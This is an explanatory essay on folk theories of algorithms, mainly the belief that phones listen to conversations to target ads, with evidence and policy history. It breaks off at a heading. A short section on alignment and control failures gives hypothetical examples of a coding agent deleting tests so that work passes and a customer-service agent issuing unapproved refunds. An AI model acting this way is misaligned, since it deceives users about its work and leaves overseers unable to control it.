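# Folk Theories of AI and Public Demands for Oversight

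## What folk theories of algorithms are, and how they could distort demands for oversight

A folk theory is an informal explanation that people use to understand and predict a system whose workings they cannot see. Psychologists have described folk theories of physics, biology and other people's minds. Over the past decade or so, researchers who study how people use computers have documented folk theories of algorithms, the automatic procedures that determine which posts fill a social media feed, which song plays next or which advertisement appears. Companies publish little about how these procedures work, so users come up with their own explanations. For example, a user may conclude that Instagram favours celebrities because they bring in money, or that a phone must be listening to private conversations because an advertisement for running shoes appeared an hour after a chat about running.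 People also guess at how chatbots work.

People's beliefs about a technology also affect what they want done about it. They answer polls, file complaints, join campaigns, sue and vote, all of which can put pressure on lawmakers, regulators and companies to control the technology. Such pressure is a demand for oversight. According to the distortion claim, false folk theories of AI steer these demands toward imagined harms and away from real failures. The claim is plausible, but it combines several assertions, some of which are much harder to establish than others.

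### Folk does not mean false

A folk theory is an explanation that people put together informally and without instruction, and it may or may not be correct. In 2018 DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues added, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, that people judge these theories mainly by their usefulness. One of their interviewees, a student newly arrived in the United States from India, noticed that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags. The student started adding hashtags to photographs, reached more of the intended audience, and concluded that hashtags were the main thing driving distribution on Instagram. Whether or not that was true, the theory was "good enough" for the student's purposes.

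*The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) reviews evidence that lay explanations have many gaps. People asked how a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle works may name only one or two correct components. Working scientists have similar gaps in their models, and they use rough sketches and rely on colleagues for what they don't understand. Most researchers who use brain scanners, for example, know little about how the scanner's signals become an image. Science still works because scientists know whom to trust on which question, and Keil argues that lay people, even children, have a simpler version of this skill. A person with a crude theory of how feeds work may therefore still do well by listening to the right people.

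The same group can also hold both true and false beliefs. Ridley, in *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories*, surveyed 19 users of the music service Spotify. Eleven thought that algorithms alone chose their recommendations, but people at Spotify also help choose them. This is a misbelief, meaning a folk theory, or part of one, that the available evidence contradicts. It starts from an accurate observation, or kernel of truth, which is that algorithms do most of the choosing. One user's summary, "I'm feeding it, it feeds me", is a fair description of how a recommender system learns from its listeners.

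### Where the theories come from

People build folk theories mostly from their own experience of what a system shows them. DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, recruited on and around an American campus, about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. They also asked each person to arrange cards bearing possible ranking factors into a model of the feed. About 89% drew on what they had seen on the platform. An exchange student ruled out location as a factor on Instagram because posts from friends in the United States did not come ahead of posts from friends in Singapore. A Facebook user took the button for hiding a certain kind of content as proof that content must count in the ranking. These inferences are reasonable but rest on thin evidence, and a little more evidence helps a good deal. When Eslami and colleagues, in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, showed Facebook users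 an interface with visible hints of how the algorithm worked, the users quickly developed theories.

Half of the people DeVito and colleagues interviewed also used information from outside the platform, from friends, partners and magazines. One woman had noticed that comments seemed to affect what she saw, but began to rely on the idea only after her boyfriend, who had read it on Reddit, confirmed it. In *Algorithmic Gossiping*, Cao, Wen and Liu (2025) asked 16 users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to spend four days filling their feed with a new topic and three days getting rid of it, and to keep a diary of the ideas about the algorithm that they had, heard and passed on. Participants said that talking an idea through forced them to work out what they believed, and that agreement made them surer of it. They tended to keep quiet about ideas that clashed with their own experience.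 One man did not try a vlogger's tip about Douyin's settings because a friend had once told him it would not work.

Only six of the 16 participants ended with a structured account of how the recommendations worked, and five of those six were frequent sharers. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that gossip turns passing hunches into theories. They may be right, but with numbers this small, it is just as possible that people share more once they have a theory because they have more to say.

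When people can't learn how something works from observation or friends, they reason by analogy, as when someone who has never studied electricity pictures it as water in a pipe. With algorithms, they often reason from how businesses work. One interviewee, for example, concluded that Instagram favours celebrities by asking what would earn the company money. In Germany, interviews with 30 internet users identified five theories, centred on economic motives, personal interaction, popularity, categorization and "algorithmic thinking". A follow-up survey of 331 people found that all were also held more widely except the last, which was probably less common because it rested on wrong assumptions about what algorithms can do.

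People also form these theories from news and companies' own material. Interviewees cited magazine articles and Facebook's help pages, and marketing can shape theories too. The interviewees who relied on outside sources alone all had below-average internet skills, so a misleading headline or product claim may most influence the people least able to check it. Many of the resulting theories are also judgments. *Folk theories of algorithms* (2020) sorted the answers from a representative Norwegian survey into five theories, in which algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. People who think algorithms are exploitative need little prompting to complain about them.

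DeVito and colleagues classed 60.7% of these theories as malleable, because their holders readily changed them when shown new factors, and 28.6% as rigid. People with rigid theories had mostly built them alone, using information from the platform and their own inferences. This seems to conflict with the Douyin diaries, where contact with other people made participants surer of their theories. The explanation may be whether others disagree, since the diarists described being challenged as useful, and someone who theorizes alone is never challenged. Theories also go out of date. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) points out that platforms keep changing, so users have to keep re-evaluating what they believe.

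### When lay prediction works

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether modern AI is too complicated for ordinary people to predict, with a preregistered hypothesis and 1,250 participants in the United States. Each participant saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no explanation of the ranking. After practice rounds with feedback, participants saw pairs of new posts and predicted which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

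The hypothesis was that people succeed only when an algorithm meets three conditions at once. Its underlying concept must be available, meaning that it comes readily to mind in that setting: likes do, the share of commas in a post's punctuation does not. It must be compact, either a single idea or several that people already lump together, as they lump likes, views and reposts into "engagement". And it must be aligned, in the sense that the person and the algorithm apply the concept alike. A ranking by humour fails if the two disagree about what is funny. (In AI safety "alignment" means something else, whether a system pursues what people intended.)

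Participants predicted 85% of pairs correctly when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% when it missed at least one. Their accuracy was at least 79.6% for every algorithm that met all three and at most 61.6% for every other algorithm. Meeting only one or two of the conditions made no detectable difference.

How well people predicted a ranking depended little on its complexity. They did well when a large language model had scored each post for writing quality or for how factual it sounded, although nobody could follow the model's calculations. They did badly on the comma ranking, which anyone could compute by hand. To predict a system, a person only needs to reach the same answer, which is easy when the system accurately tracks a familiar concept.

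The same experiment shows how people can hold a wrong theory and have little reason to reconsider it. Among participants whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought that engagement mattered. One woman put the shorter post on top and was right 87% of the time, because length happened to correlate with the likes, reposts and views that her algorithm used. When practice rounds contradicted other participants, they added factors to their theories without deciding how the factors combined, and after that almost no result could refute the theories.

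The test was limited to a single online session and to political posts, and it included few rankings that platforms actually run. Real feeds mix many signals, so most would probably fail the compactness condition, and users would do worse. Popowski and colleagues also caution that people can predict a system's ordinary behaviour without knowing its internals, but often need that knowledge to notice its errors. This matters for oversight because regulators need to know about those errors.

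### Feeling sure

People also overrate how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

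Part of the reason may be that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. It is less clear what the drop in ratings measures. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so trying to explain something may lower people's confidence in general as well as reveal a particular gap in their understanding.

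Feeds and chatbots seem likely to produce this illusion of understanding because people use them fluently every day. A folk theory may still be true, but the illusion makes people who hold a false one less likely to check it before signing a petition. There is no reason to think legislators are immune.

### How a scare becomes a law

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives the best-known account of how a confident but mistaken private belief might become law. It starts from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people judge an event as more likely the more easily they can think of an example. People who know little about a risk take the apparent beliefs of others as information, and people who privately doubt the risk may keep quiet to avoid looking callous. As more people voice concern, the risk comes to mind more easily and seems larger,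 which leads still more people to speak up. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Campaigners can set one off deliberately, and officials respond because urging calm looks like indifference.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a dump holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the dump overflowed. Local newspapers ran frightening stories, and a resident named Lois Gibbs organized petitions, urged neighbours to report every ailment and took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. In 1978 the state's health commissioner and then President Carter declared emergencies. An expert panel reviewed the evidence in 1980 and endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this made almost no difference. That year 80% of Americans polled wanted prompt federal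 action on abandoned waste sites, and Congress passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years.

Kuran and Sunstein object to misplaced priorities. Tobacco was killing some 400,000 Americans a year, and poor diet and lack of exercise another 300,000, yet governments spent very little to address either. This illustrates displacement, the last step of the distortion claim, in which an imagined harm diverts attention or effort from a real one.

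The Love Canal example is weaker than it looks. Kuran and Sunstein wrote that follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends among the residents. But *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration* (Scott, 2008) reported that the state health department had preliminary findings of higher rates of birth defects and of bladder and kidney cancer among them. These findings do not prove that the waste was to blame, but they make it hard to call the fear imaginary. The Environmental Protection Agency was also drafting a law before the publicity began, so the cascade did not create the law from nothing. Comparing government spending on waste with the harm tobacco did to smokers shows poor priorities, but it does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to fighting smoking.

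Kuran and Sunstein concede that such campaigns often do good by rousing a passive public. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object to Sunstein's programme on the different ground that public judgments about risk also express cultural values, so the public is not always mistaken when it disagrees with experts. Two people can agree on every fact about an automated hiring system and still disagree about whether a machine should turn applicants down.

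### The failures that oversight might miss

The distortion claim also requires a real harm that folk theories draw attention away from. For AI, the relevant harms are failures of alignment and control. In an alignment failure, an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent might delete the tests. In a control failure, people cannot notice, limit or stop what a system does. For example, a shop's customer-service agent might start issuing refunds that nobody approved, and the staff might find out a month later and then be unable to switch it off without shutting down the whole shop.

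An AI system can act against its user's wishes while remaining under control, as when it deletes a programmer's tests and the programmer catches the change within a minute. A system that nobody can switch off may, for now, be doing exactly what its owner wants. Neither failure is likely to show in a feed or a chat window, where most people form their theories, so ordinary experience gives them little reason to think of it. This makes it more plausible that folk theories distort demands for oversight of AI than demands for action on visible problems such as potholes.

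### Testing the claim in four steps

The claim holds in a given case only if the belief is common and false, it shapes what people demand, the demand reaches lawmakers, regulators or companies, and their response takes effort away from a real failure. A belief that doesn't meet all of these conditions may still do damage in some other way.

Showing that a belief is common requires a representative survey, and a study of 19 Spotify users is not enough. Even a good survey can mislead if people say yes when asked whether their phones spy on them in order to express distrust of phone companies. Showing that the belief is false requires technical tests, internal documents or an investigation with access to the system. A company's denial is weak evidence, and so is a lack of proof when the system is secret. This step in the argument fails if few people hold the belief or if a substantial part of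 it is true. Love Canal is a reason to give the date of any verdict that a belief is false, since later evidence may change it.

Folk theories don't necessarily shape demands for oversight. The best evidence that they do would be an experiment in which correcting a belief changes what people ask for. The next best would be a survey in which believers want different measures from non-believers with the same level of trust in companies and government. If both groups want the same measures, their demands probably rest on distrust, or on values of the kind that Kahan and colleagues describe, rather than on the belief.

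The evidence for the third step is mostly written records of bills, hearings, investigations, settlements or product changes that followed the public pressure and either cite the belief or clearly respond to it. It counts against the step if officials did nothing or were already acting for other reasons. The Superfund law was drafted early but passed because of the publicity, so it is a mixed case. An agency may also receive a mistaken complaint and correct the mistake, which is how oversight should work.

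Displacement is the hardest step to show, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Good evidence would be a bill on a real failure that lost its place on the calendar, or an agency that moved investigators from a real failure to an imagined one. It is not enough that an imagined harm got more headlines than a real one in the same year, since the real one might have been ignored anyway. The claim of displacement fails if both problems got attention, or if an inquiry that began with the imagined harm uncovered a real one. Sunstein (2005) points out in *Precautions against What?* that precautions create hazards of their own, so a bad law can do harm without displacing a good one.

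## The listening phone: why the belief persists

The listening belief, that phones or other devices record private conversations to choose advertisements, is probably the best-known folk theory of algorithms. People who hold it tend to describe mentioning a product to somebody and soon afterwards seeing an advertisement for it, though they are sure they never searched for it. Researchers have looked for phone apps that do this and have not found one. It is easier to establish that the belief is common than to determine whether it is false, because it comes in several versions, some harder to rule out than others.

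### A song-recognition feature and a misquoted professor

Sophos News' *Facebook says no, it's not using your phone's microphone to spy* (2016) traces the rumours to 2014, when Facebook introduced a feature that used the phone's microphone to identify songs and television programmes. So the Facebook app had a reason to ask for the microphone, and it could recognize some of what was playing in the room.

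In May 2016 a television station in Tampa, Florida, turned the rumour into international news. It filmed Kelli Burns, a professor, talking about safaris in front of her phone, after which her Facebook page showed a popular safari story that a friend had posted. The Independent ran the headline *Facebook is using smartphones to listen to what people say, professor suggests*, but its article reported that Burns was not convinced and might have been searching for the same things she talked about. The claim soon reached Pakistan and Armenia. Burns tried to stop it, telling the Washington Post, "I don't believe it and I don't have any evidence of it." The Daily Herald carried the Post's report as *No, Facebook doesn't eavesdrop on your phone*. The station did not correct the online version of its segment.

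On 2 June 2016 Facebook denied that it used the microphone to choose advertisements or News Feed stories. It said the app used the microphone only when the user had given permission and was actively using a feature that needed audio, such as video recording.

In October 2025 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, which Meta owns along with Facebook, was still repeating the denial in a "myth-busting" video, according to NDTV's *We Do Not Listen To Your Microphone* (2025). In the summer of 2026 Muir complained in *No your phone isn't listening to you* (2026) that the story was "doing the rounds again".

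### How many people believe it, and which people

Consumer Reports surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,006 American adults by telephone in May 2019. It found that 43% of smartphone owners believed their phone recorded conversations without their permission.

*My phone must be listening!* (Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed survey, conducted online in spring 2023 with 886 smartphone users, 300 in the United States and 293 each in the Netherlands and Poland. Respondents read that people sometimes receive an advertisement for something they have recently talked about, "coincidental or not", and rated several explanations. In the United States, 72% thought it at least somewhat likely that a phone or other device had been listening, compared with 55.8% in the Netherlands and 57.1% in Poland.

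The two American figures do not show that the belief spread between 2019 and 2023. Consumer Reports asked whether phones record without permission, while Segijn and colleagues counted everyone who found listening "somewhat" likely as an explanation for a particular kind of advertisement. Segijn and colleagues also recruited from online survey panels, whose members may differ from other people even though quotas matched the samples to each country's population.

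Segijn and colleagues asked an open question before mentioning any explanation, which made it less likely that people were only voicing distrust of phone companies. Among Americans who said they had received such an advertisement, 47.2% mentioned listening unprompted, compared with 27.6% in Poland and 20.2% in the Netherlands. The real shares are probably higher, since the coders excluded answers that only hinted at listening, such as "I talked about x and then I saw a message about x".

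In all three countries, people who had received an advertisement that matched a conversation believed more strongly that their phones were listening. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans who had had this experience gave an average rating of 4.97, compared with 3.85 among those who had not. Belief was also stronger among people who had noticed such advertisements more often, had heard more such stories from others, or remembered a shorter gap between the conversation and the advertisement. Conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to suspect secret activity behind events, had the strongest correlation with belief in the United States and the Netherlands, at 0.38 and 0.37, and a weaker one in Poland, at 0.28. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) Even a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in belief.

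Segijn and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they cannot tell whether experience produces the belief or the other way round. Someone who already suspects that their phone is listening will be quicker to see an advertisement as a match.

Tech savviness made no detectable difference in any of the three countries. The scale measured confidence and enthusiasm, with statements such as "I love exploring all the features that any technological gadget has to offer", so this result does not show that knowledge makes no difference. Segijn and colleagues had also planned to measure awareness of algorithms, but they dropped the measure because it could not separate respondents who understood data collection from those who merely suspected it.

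Many respondents also held more than one theory, combining the belief in listening with a roughly correct picture of how targeting works. Americans overall rated listening at 4.69, below three sound explanations: that the conversation had made the advertisement more noticeable (5.04), that the advertisement drew on online data about their interests (4.99), and that it followed from their earlier online activity (4.98). Americans who had experienced a match rated listening slightly above the two data explanations.

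### How an advertisement can match a conversation without a microphone

Suppose Eva tells her friend Jan over coffee that she wants to buy a tent. That evening Jan, who has never searched for tents, sees an advertisement for one.

Eva has been looking at tents on a retailer's website. The site contains a Facebook pixel, a tiny transparent image that lets Facebook record which pages visitors view and what they put in the shopping cart. Google can learn much the same by combining her searches, her trips in Google Maps and the mailing lists she joined using her Gmail address.

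Facebook can link Eva to Jan through their friend lists, and location data can show that their phones were in the same café for an hour. In his 2025 video, Mosseri said that the ads a user sees depend partly on the people they interact with, The Tribune reported. If friends tend to want similar things, showing Jan an ad for a tent is a reasonable bet.

Jan also left a record of his own last year, when he bought hiking boots with a loyalty card tied to his phone number. Data brokers compile and sell consumer records like this one, and a platform can match the phone number to his account. The retailer then pays to reach people interested in the outdoors, including Jan. He might have scrolled past the advertisement on any other day, but he notices it because of the conversation.

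The ad may also have come first. Perhaps the retailer's campaign had been running for a week and both friends had scrolled past it, which put tents on Eva's mind. Mosseri also gave this explanation, along with chance, according to HotHardware's *Is Instagram Eavesdropping Your Phone's Mic?*.

Jan can check hardly any of this. He sees a conversation and an advertisement, and he knows that a microphone was on the table. A commenter on New Atlas' *Your phone isn't secretly listening to you* (2019) had taken a call from a man who mentioned his Ford pickup, and had then seen several advertisements for Ford trucks. The commenter had never researched Fords and would not accept that this was chance. It may well not have been chance, because the caller had a Ford and the article describes how Facebook could log call records on Android phones. The commenter knew their own search history, but not what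 Facebook knew about the caller.

### What researchers found when they looked for recordings

Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) ran the largest test, *Panoptispy*, at Northeastern University. They collected 17,260 Android apps, 15,627 from Google Play and the rest from three Chinese app stores, and first examined the code without running it. About 44% of the apps asked for permission to record audio. Facebook's code was inside 48% of them.

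They then ran 9,100 of the apps on ten real phones, choosing mainly apps that asked for the camera or microphone. In each app, a program made 5,000 random taps and swipes over a period of up to 16 minutes. The phones' internet traffic passed through a server that decrypted it, and software searched it for the bytes that mark the start of image, audio and video files. To check the method, the team wrote an app that uploaded every file type they were looking for, and they recovered everything except raw, uncompressed audio.

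No app sent out an audio recording. The team found 21 transmissions of images or video, and classed 12 as leaks because users would not have expected them or because the files were sent unencrypted. The food-delivery app GoPuff started recording its own screen as soon as the user opened it and sent the video, which could include the customer's postal code, to Appsee, an analytics company. Android required no permission for this, and users were not notified. GoPuff removed Appsee's code after the researchers got in touch. Several photo-editing apps also uploaded users' pictures to company servers without making this clear.

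Journalists then misreported this result. In an article meant to correct the belief that phones listen to their users, Consumer Reports told its readers that 9,000 apps were secretly taking screenshots or recording video of smartphone activity. In fact, 9,000 is roughly the number of apps that the team ran.

The test had limits, most of which Pan and colleagues acknowledge. The program tapped at random, so it could not log in to accounts and never reached many features. The team did not study what apps do in the background, and they tested no iPhone apps. Above all, their software could not recognize a recording that an app had already turned into text. They had found that two voice assistants, Hound and Robin, transcribed speech on the phone and uploaded only the words. Kröger and Raschke (2019), in *Is My Phone Listening in?*, conclude that the approach "would only uncover highly unsophisticated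 eavesdropping attempts".

New Atlas describes a more direct experiment that the security company Wandera ran in 2019. Its staff put an iPhone and a Samsung phone in a room and played pet-food advertisements for 30 minutes a day over three days, with two phones in a silent room as a control. They gave the apps full permissions. No pet-food advertisements appeared on the phones, and data use, battery use and background activity were nearly the same in both rooms. The control group makes this much better evidence than Burns's safari, though the experiment covered only a few phones, one topic and three days.

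Other researchers have found companies using microphones for advertising in narrower ways. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 234 Android apps constantly listening for ultrasonic beacons, signals too high for people to hear, which companies play in shops or hide in television commercials to track what people see and where they go. For *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022), researchers created fictional users with different interests, had them use Amazon's Echo speakers, and compared the web advertisements they later saw with those shown to a control user. They found that Amazon inferred interests from requests made to the speaker and used them to target advertisements, which its policies had not clearly stated. The researchers did not test whether Amazon also used overheard talk.

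*DiDOTS* (2024), a study of how to hide signs of dementia in transcribed speech, included a later scan of 10,070 apps. It found that many popular apps could collect audio and that most of those could transcribe it. Nearly all of the transcription code was for voice search, but the apps' public descriptions rarely mentioned it. A user who finds that a shopping app can turn speech into text has some reason to be suspicious.

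### The traffic check and how an app could get around it

One common argument against the belief, made in 2017 by former Facebook product manager Antonio García Martínez, is that constant recording would use too much data to stay hidden. For example, an internet phone call uses about 24 kilobits (3 kilobytes) per second in each direction. At that rate, a phone that streamed its owner's surroundings for 16 waking hours would upload about 173 megabytes a day, or more than 5 gigabytes a month, which people would see on their phone bills.

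García Martínez assumed 12 hours of audio a day, which gives about 130 megabytes per person. For the roughly 150 million Americans who then used Facebook every day, that comes to about 20 petabytes a day, more than thirty times what Facebook was taking in from all sources.

This rules out continuous streaming of speech, but it is much weaker evidence against an app that processes speech on the phone, as Kröger and Raschke point out. If the phone heard 20,000 words a day and transcribed them at six characters a word, the transcript would be about 120 kilobytes. That is less than a thousandth of the size of the audio and would not stand out from the phone's ordinary traffic. The app could also record only at certain times or places.

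García Martínez argued that to use keyword spotting, an advertiser would need to listen for millions of product names, and the strain on the processor would show. Kröger and Raschke reply that an app could instead listen for words that signal interest, such as "love" or "enjoyed", and analyse only the few seconds around them. Somebody had already patented that method, with targeted advertising as a stated purpose. Processors far weaker than a phone's can spot a small set of words.

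A patent does not show that a company has built the technology it describes. Kröger and Raschke found no evidence that any company was listening to conversations to target advertisements. They concluded that nobody had disproved it either, and that the companies controlling the operating systems would be the hardest to catch, because nothing on the phone supervises them.

The evidence contradicts the belief that ordinary apps stream people's conversations to advertisers all day. Nobody has ruled out a careful app that transcribes conversations on the phone itself, but nobody has produced a case of one either, despite strong incentives for researchers and whistleblowers to expose it. Mosseri pointed out in 2025 that phones now show an indicator light when an app uses the microphone. An American media company did sell a service that supposedly used people's conversations to target advertisements,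 but the Federal Trade Commission found that it used only email lists from data brokers and no voice data, Quartz (2026) reported.

### How many matches to expect by chance

Many people tell these stories, which still need explaining. A rough calculation shows how many would arise even if phones weren't listening. Its numbers are all assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose a person sees 100 advertisements a day, each for one of 1,000 equally common product topics, and talks about 10 of those topics in a day. Each advertisement then has a 1% chance of matching something the person talked about, so there is one match a day on average. Most matches go unnoticed, so suppose the person notices one in 20. Now suppose ordinary targeting makes matches five times as common, since people talk about what interests them and advertisers pay to reach people with those interests.

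| Assumed 30-day month, no listening | Chance alone | With ordinary targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Matching advertisements | 30 | 150 |
| Matches noticed (1 in 20) | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Probability of noticing at least one | 78% | 99.9% |

The last row assumes that matches occur independently. The figure of 100 advertisements is modest. *No, Your Phone Is Not Eavesdropping on You*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, repeats a marketing estimate of 5,000 a day without giving a source.

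Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much one uncanny advertisement should change a person's mind. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if phones listen ÷ probability of the evidence if they don't)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that phones listen, or odds of 1 to 9, and then notices a match during the month. The chance of noticing one is at most 100% if phones listen, and ordinary targeting makes it 99.9% if they don't. The ratio of these chances is almost exactly 1, so the person's estimate should stay at about 10%. Even if matches came from chance alone, the person would have a 78% chance of noticing one. The ratio would then be 1 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3, and the estimate would rise only to about 12.5%.

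A strange enough advertisement could be stronger evidence. Suppose a match for some obscure product has a 1% chance of turning up in a month if the phone isn't listening and a 20% chance if it is. The likelihood ratio is then 20, which would raise the same person's belief that the phone is listening from 10% to 69%. But people can't know the 1% figure. To estimate it, Jan would have to know what Eva had searched for, which brokers held his records and whether a retailer was running a campaign that week.

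The stories that spread also come from a very large pool of users. If a coincidence has a one-in-a-million chance of happening to a given person on a given day, it will happen to about 150 of 150 million users every day, and those users are the ones with something to report.

Counting matches for a month or two is an unreliable test because people who start counting also start looking. With 150 matches a month, someone who notices one in 20 finds 7.5. If they become suspicious and notice one in four, they find 37.5 and will conclude that the phone has got worse, although the advertisements have not changed. Hardly anyone who tells these stories has run a fair test, which would pick topics at random, discuss half of them near the phone, never mention the rest, and have someone who doesn't know which is which record the advertisements.

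### Why the belief survives the evidence

Selective noticing regularly gives believers what looks like confirmation, and repetition probably adds to it. People tend to find a statement truer the more often they have met it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Segijn and colleagues suggest that this effect may be at work here, since people who had heard more stories from others believed more strongly. The correlation was 0.34 in the United States, 0.23 in Poland and 0.18 in the Netherlands. This is consistent with the effect but doesn't prove it, because believers may also seek out such stories or remember them better.

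News coverage also repeats the claim, sometimes in garbled form. In August 2019 Bloomberg revealed that Facebook had hired contractors to transcribe audio from its Messenger app in order to check its automatic transcription. Facebook said the users had opted in to transcription, although some reports questioned how clearly it had told them about human reviewers. New Atlas describes headlines along the lines of "Facebook admits it was listening to your private conversations". Contractors had listened to private conversations, but nobody showed that the recordings were used for advertising.

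Distrust also sustains the belief. The Scientific American piece describes a friend of its writer who kept his belief through six months of articles sent to change his mind, and attributes this to broken trust in technology companies. A listener who distrusts a company can reasonably discount its denial, because the company would deny eavesdropping whether or not it was listening. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so the denial should barely change the listener's belief. The same holds for Mosseri's remarks about battery drain and indicator lights if the listener has no other source for those claims.

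The usual correction can also backfire because it amounts to saying that the company doesn't need to listen, since it already knows where people go, what they buy and who their friends are. Muir calls the truth more mundane and in a way much worse. People who hear this learn that they were right to suspect surveillance, even if it doesn't involve the microphone, which gives them little reason to trust Facebook more.

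The companies' practices also keep changing, sometimes in ways that bring them closer to the rumour. In the same month as Mosseri's video, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalize content and advertisements. Its assistant, Meta AI, had more than a billion monthly users. Someone who asks it about prams may now see advertisements for prams as a result. The user is addressing the assistant, so this is not eavesdropping, but the statement "Meta uses what I say to choose my ads" is more accurate than it was in 2016.

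### Whether corrections work

There is little direct evidence on whether people can be talked out of the belief. *More Than Just Data*, a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University study by Abu Dayeh, Al Attiyah and colleagues, surveyed 35 people, including students and staff, and 63% thought companies used audio to target advertisements. The study also tested whether participants found other explanations compelling, but technical and legal explanations had little effect. The belief was associated with low trust in voice assistants and high concern about listening devices.

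That is what one would expect if distrust sustains the belief, but 35 people is a small sample. Even if it were random, the 63% figure would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way, and the study could easily have missed a modest effect of an explanation. The correlation also does not show whether distrust causes the belief or the belief causes distrust, since anyone who thinks a voice assistant is spying has good reason not to trust it.

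Segijn and colleagues are more hopeful. Because their respondents often cited listening when they could think of no other explanation, the researchers propose teaching people the alternatives, starting with those who are undecided. Their own survey gives some reason for doubt. On average, American respondents already rated the alternatives as more likely than listening, but most of them thought listening was likely too. A person can learn something new from an accurate explanation of pixels and data brokers, find it convincing, and still suspect that their phone is listening.

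Showing people measurements of a particular device may do better. *Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which participants read a report on how much their smart television communicated with advertising companies. Some reports showed a lot of this traffic and others showed little. In a separate check, people who rated both versions judged that the television had shared more in the high-traffic one. In the experiment itself, 16 participants with the low-traffic report remarked that it showed less than they had expected, compared with four with the high-traffic report. But the report covered only the television, and one participant commented, "I also believe that my smart phone is listening to my conversations."

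## The listening phone: what lawmakers and regulators did

By 2018, constituents were telling American politicians that their phones were listening to them. Over the next eight years, Congress, the Illinois legislature, the courts and the Federal Trade Commission all dealt with some version of this claim, or with cases that people could easily mistake for it. Their actions are the best available test of whether the belief drew official attention away from real privacy failures.

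### A senator asks Mark Zuckerberg

On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before two Senate committees. The main subject was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users from an app developer. Late in the hearing Senator Gary Peters of Michigan said that constituents and his own staff kept telling him they had talked about something with friends, though not by phone, and had soon seen advertisements for it on Facebook. The U.S. Congress transcript shows that Peters was not fully convinced. He acknowledged technical obstacles and offered the stories as an example of how little people now trusted the company.

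Peters then asked Zuckerberg for a yes or no answer on whether Facebook used audio from mobile devices "to enrich personal information about its users." Zuckerberg said no, called the idea a "conspiracy theory," and added for completeness that Facebook did record sound when people shot videos. Peters said he hoped the answer would dispel a lot of what he had been hearing.

The exchange takes up less than a page of the printed transcript, so the microphone question displaced at most a minute or two of other questioning. Peters spent the rest of his time on artificial intelligence, asking how Facebook would protect privacy while using it and what principles would guide its development. Zuckerberg conceded that many of the company's AI systems made decisions "in ways that people do not really understand". Other senators had asked whether Facebook could track people across devices or after they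 logged off, and Kamala Harris complained that Zuckerberg had not been able to answer.

A weakness of Peters's question was that Zuckerberg could truthfully say no. If Peters had asked how Facebook might learn what two friends had been talking about, an honest answer would have had to cover tracking pixels, friend lists and shop records.

Zuckerberg's answer came up again sixteen months later, after Bloomberg reported on the contractors who transcribed Messenger audio. Peters wrote to Zuckerberg that his testimony appeared to have been "at best, incomplete", and Reuters covered the complaint in *Democratic U.S. senator asks Facebook CEO if he gave 'incomplete' testimony* (2019). The full letter, published by Radio Results Network (2019), quotes a written answer that Facebook sent after the hearing. In that answer the company repeated its 2016 assurance about when the app used the microphone,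 but it had not explained what happened to the audio afterwards.

Peters asked Facebook eleven questions and gave it until 28 August to answer. One was whether it used audio files to target advertisements. Others were more productive, such as whether users who agreed to transcription had been told that human beings would do it. The Messenger story did not contradict what Zuckerberg had said about advertising, and New Atlas called Bloomberg's link between the two "somewhat disingenuous". Still, Zuckerberg's answer to a question prompted by a misbelief was on the record, and Peters could use it to press Facebook about something it had done.

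### The House committee's letters

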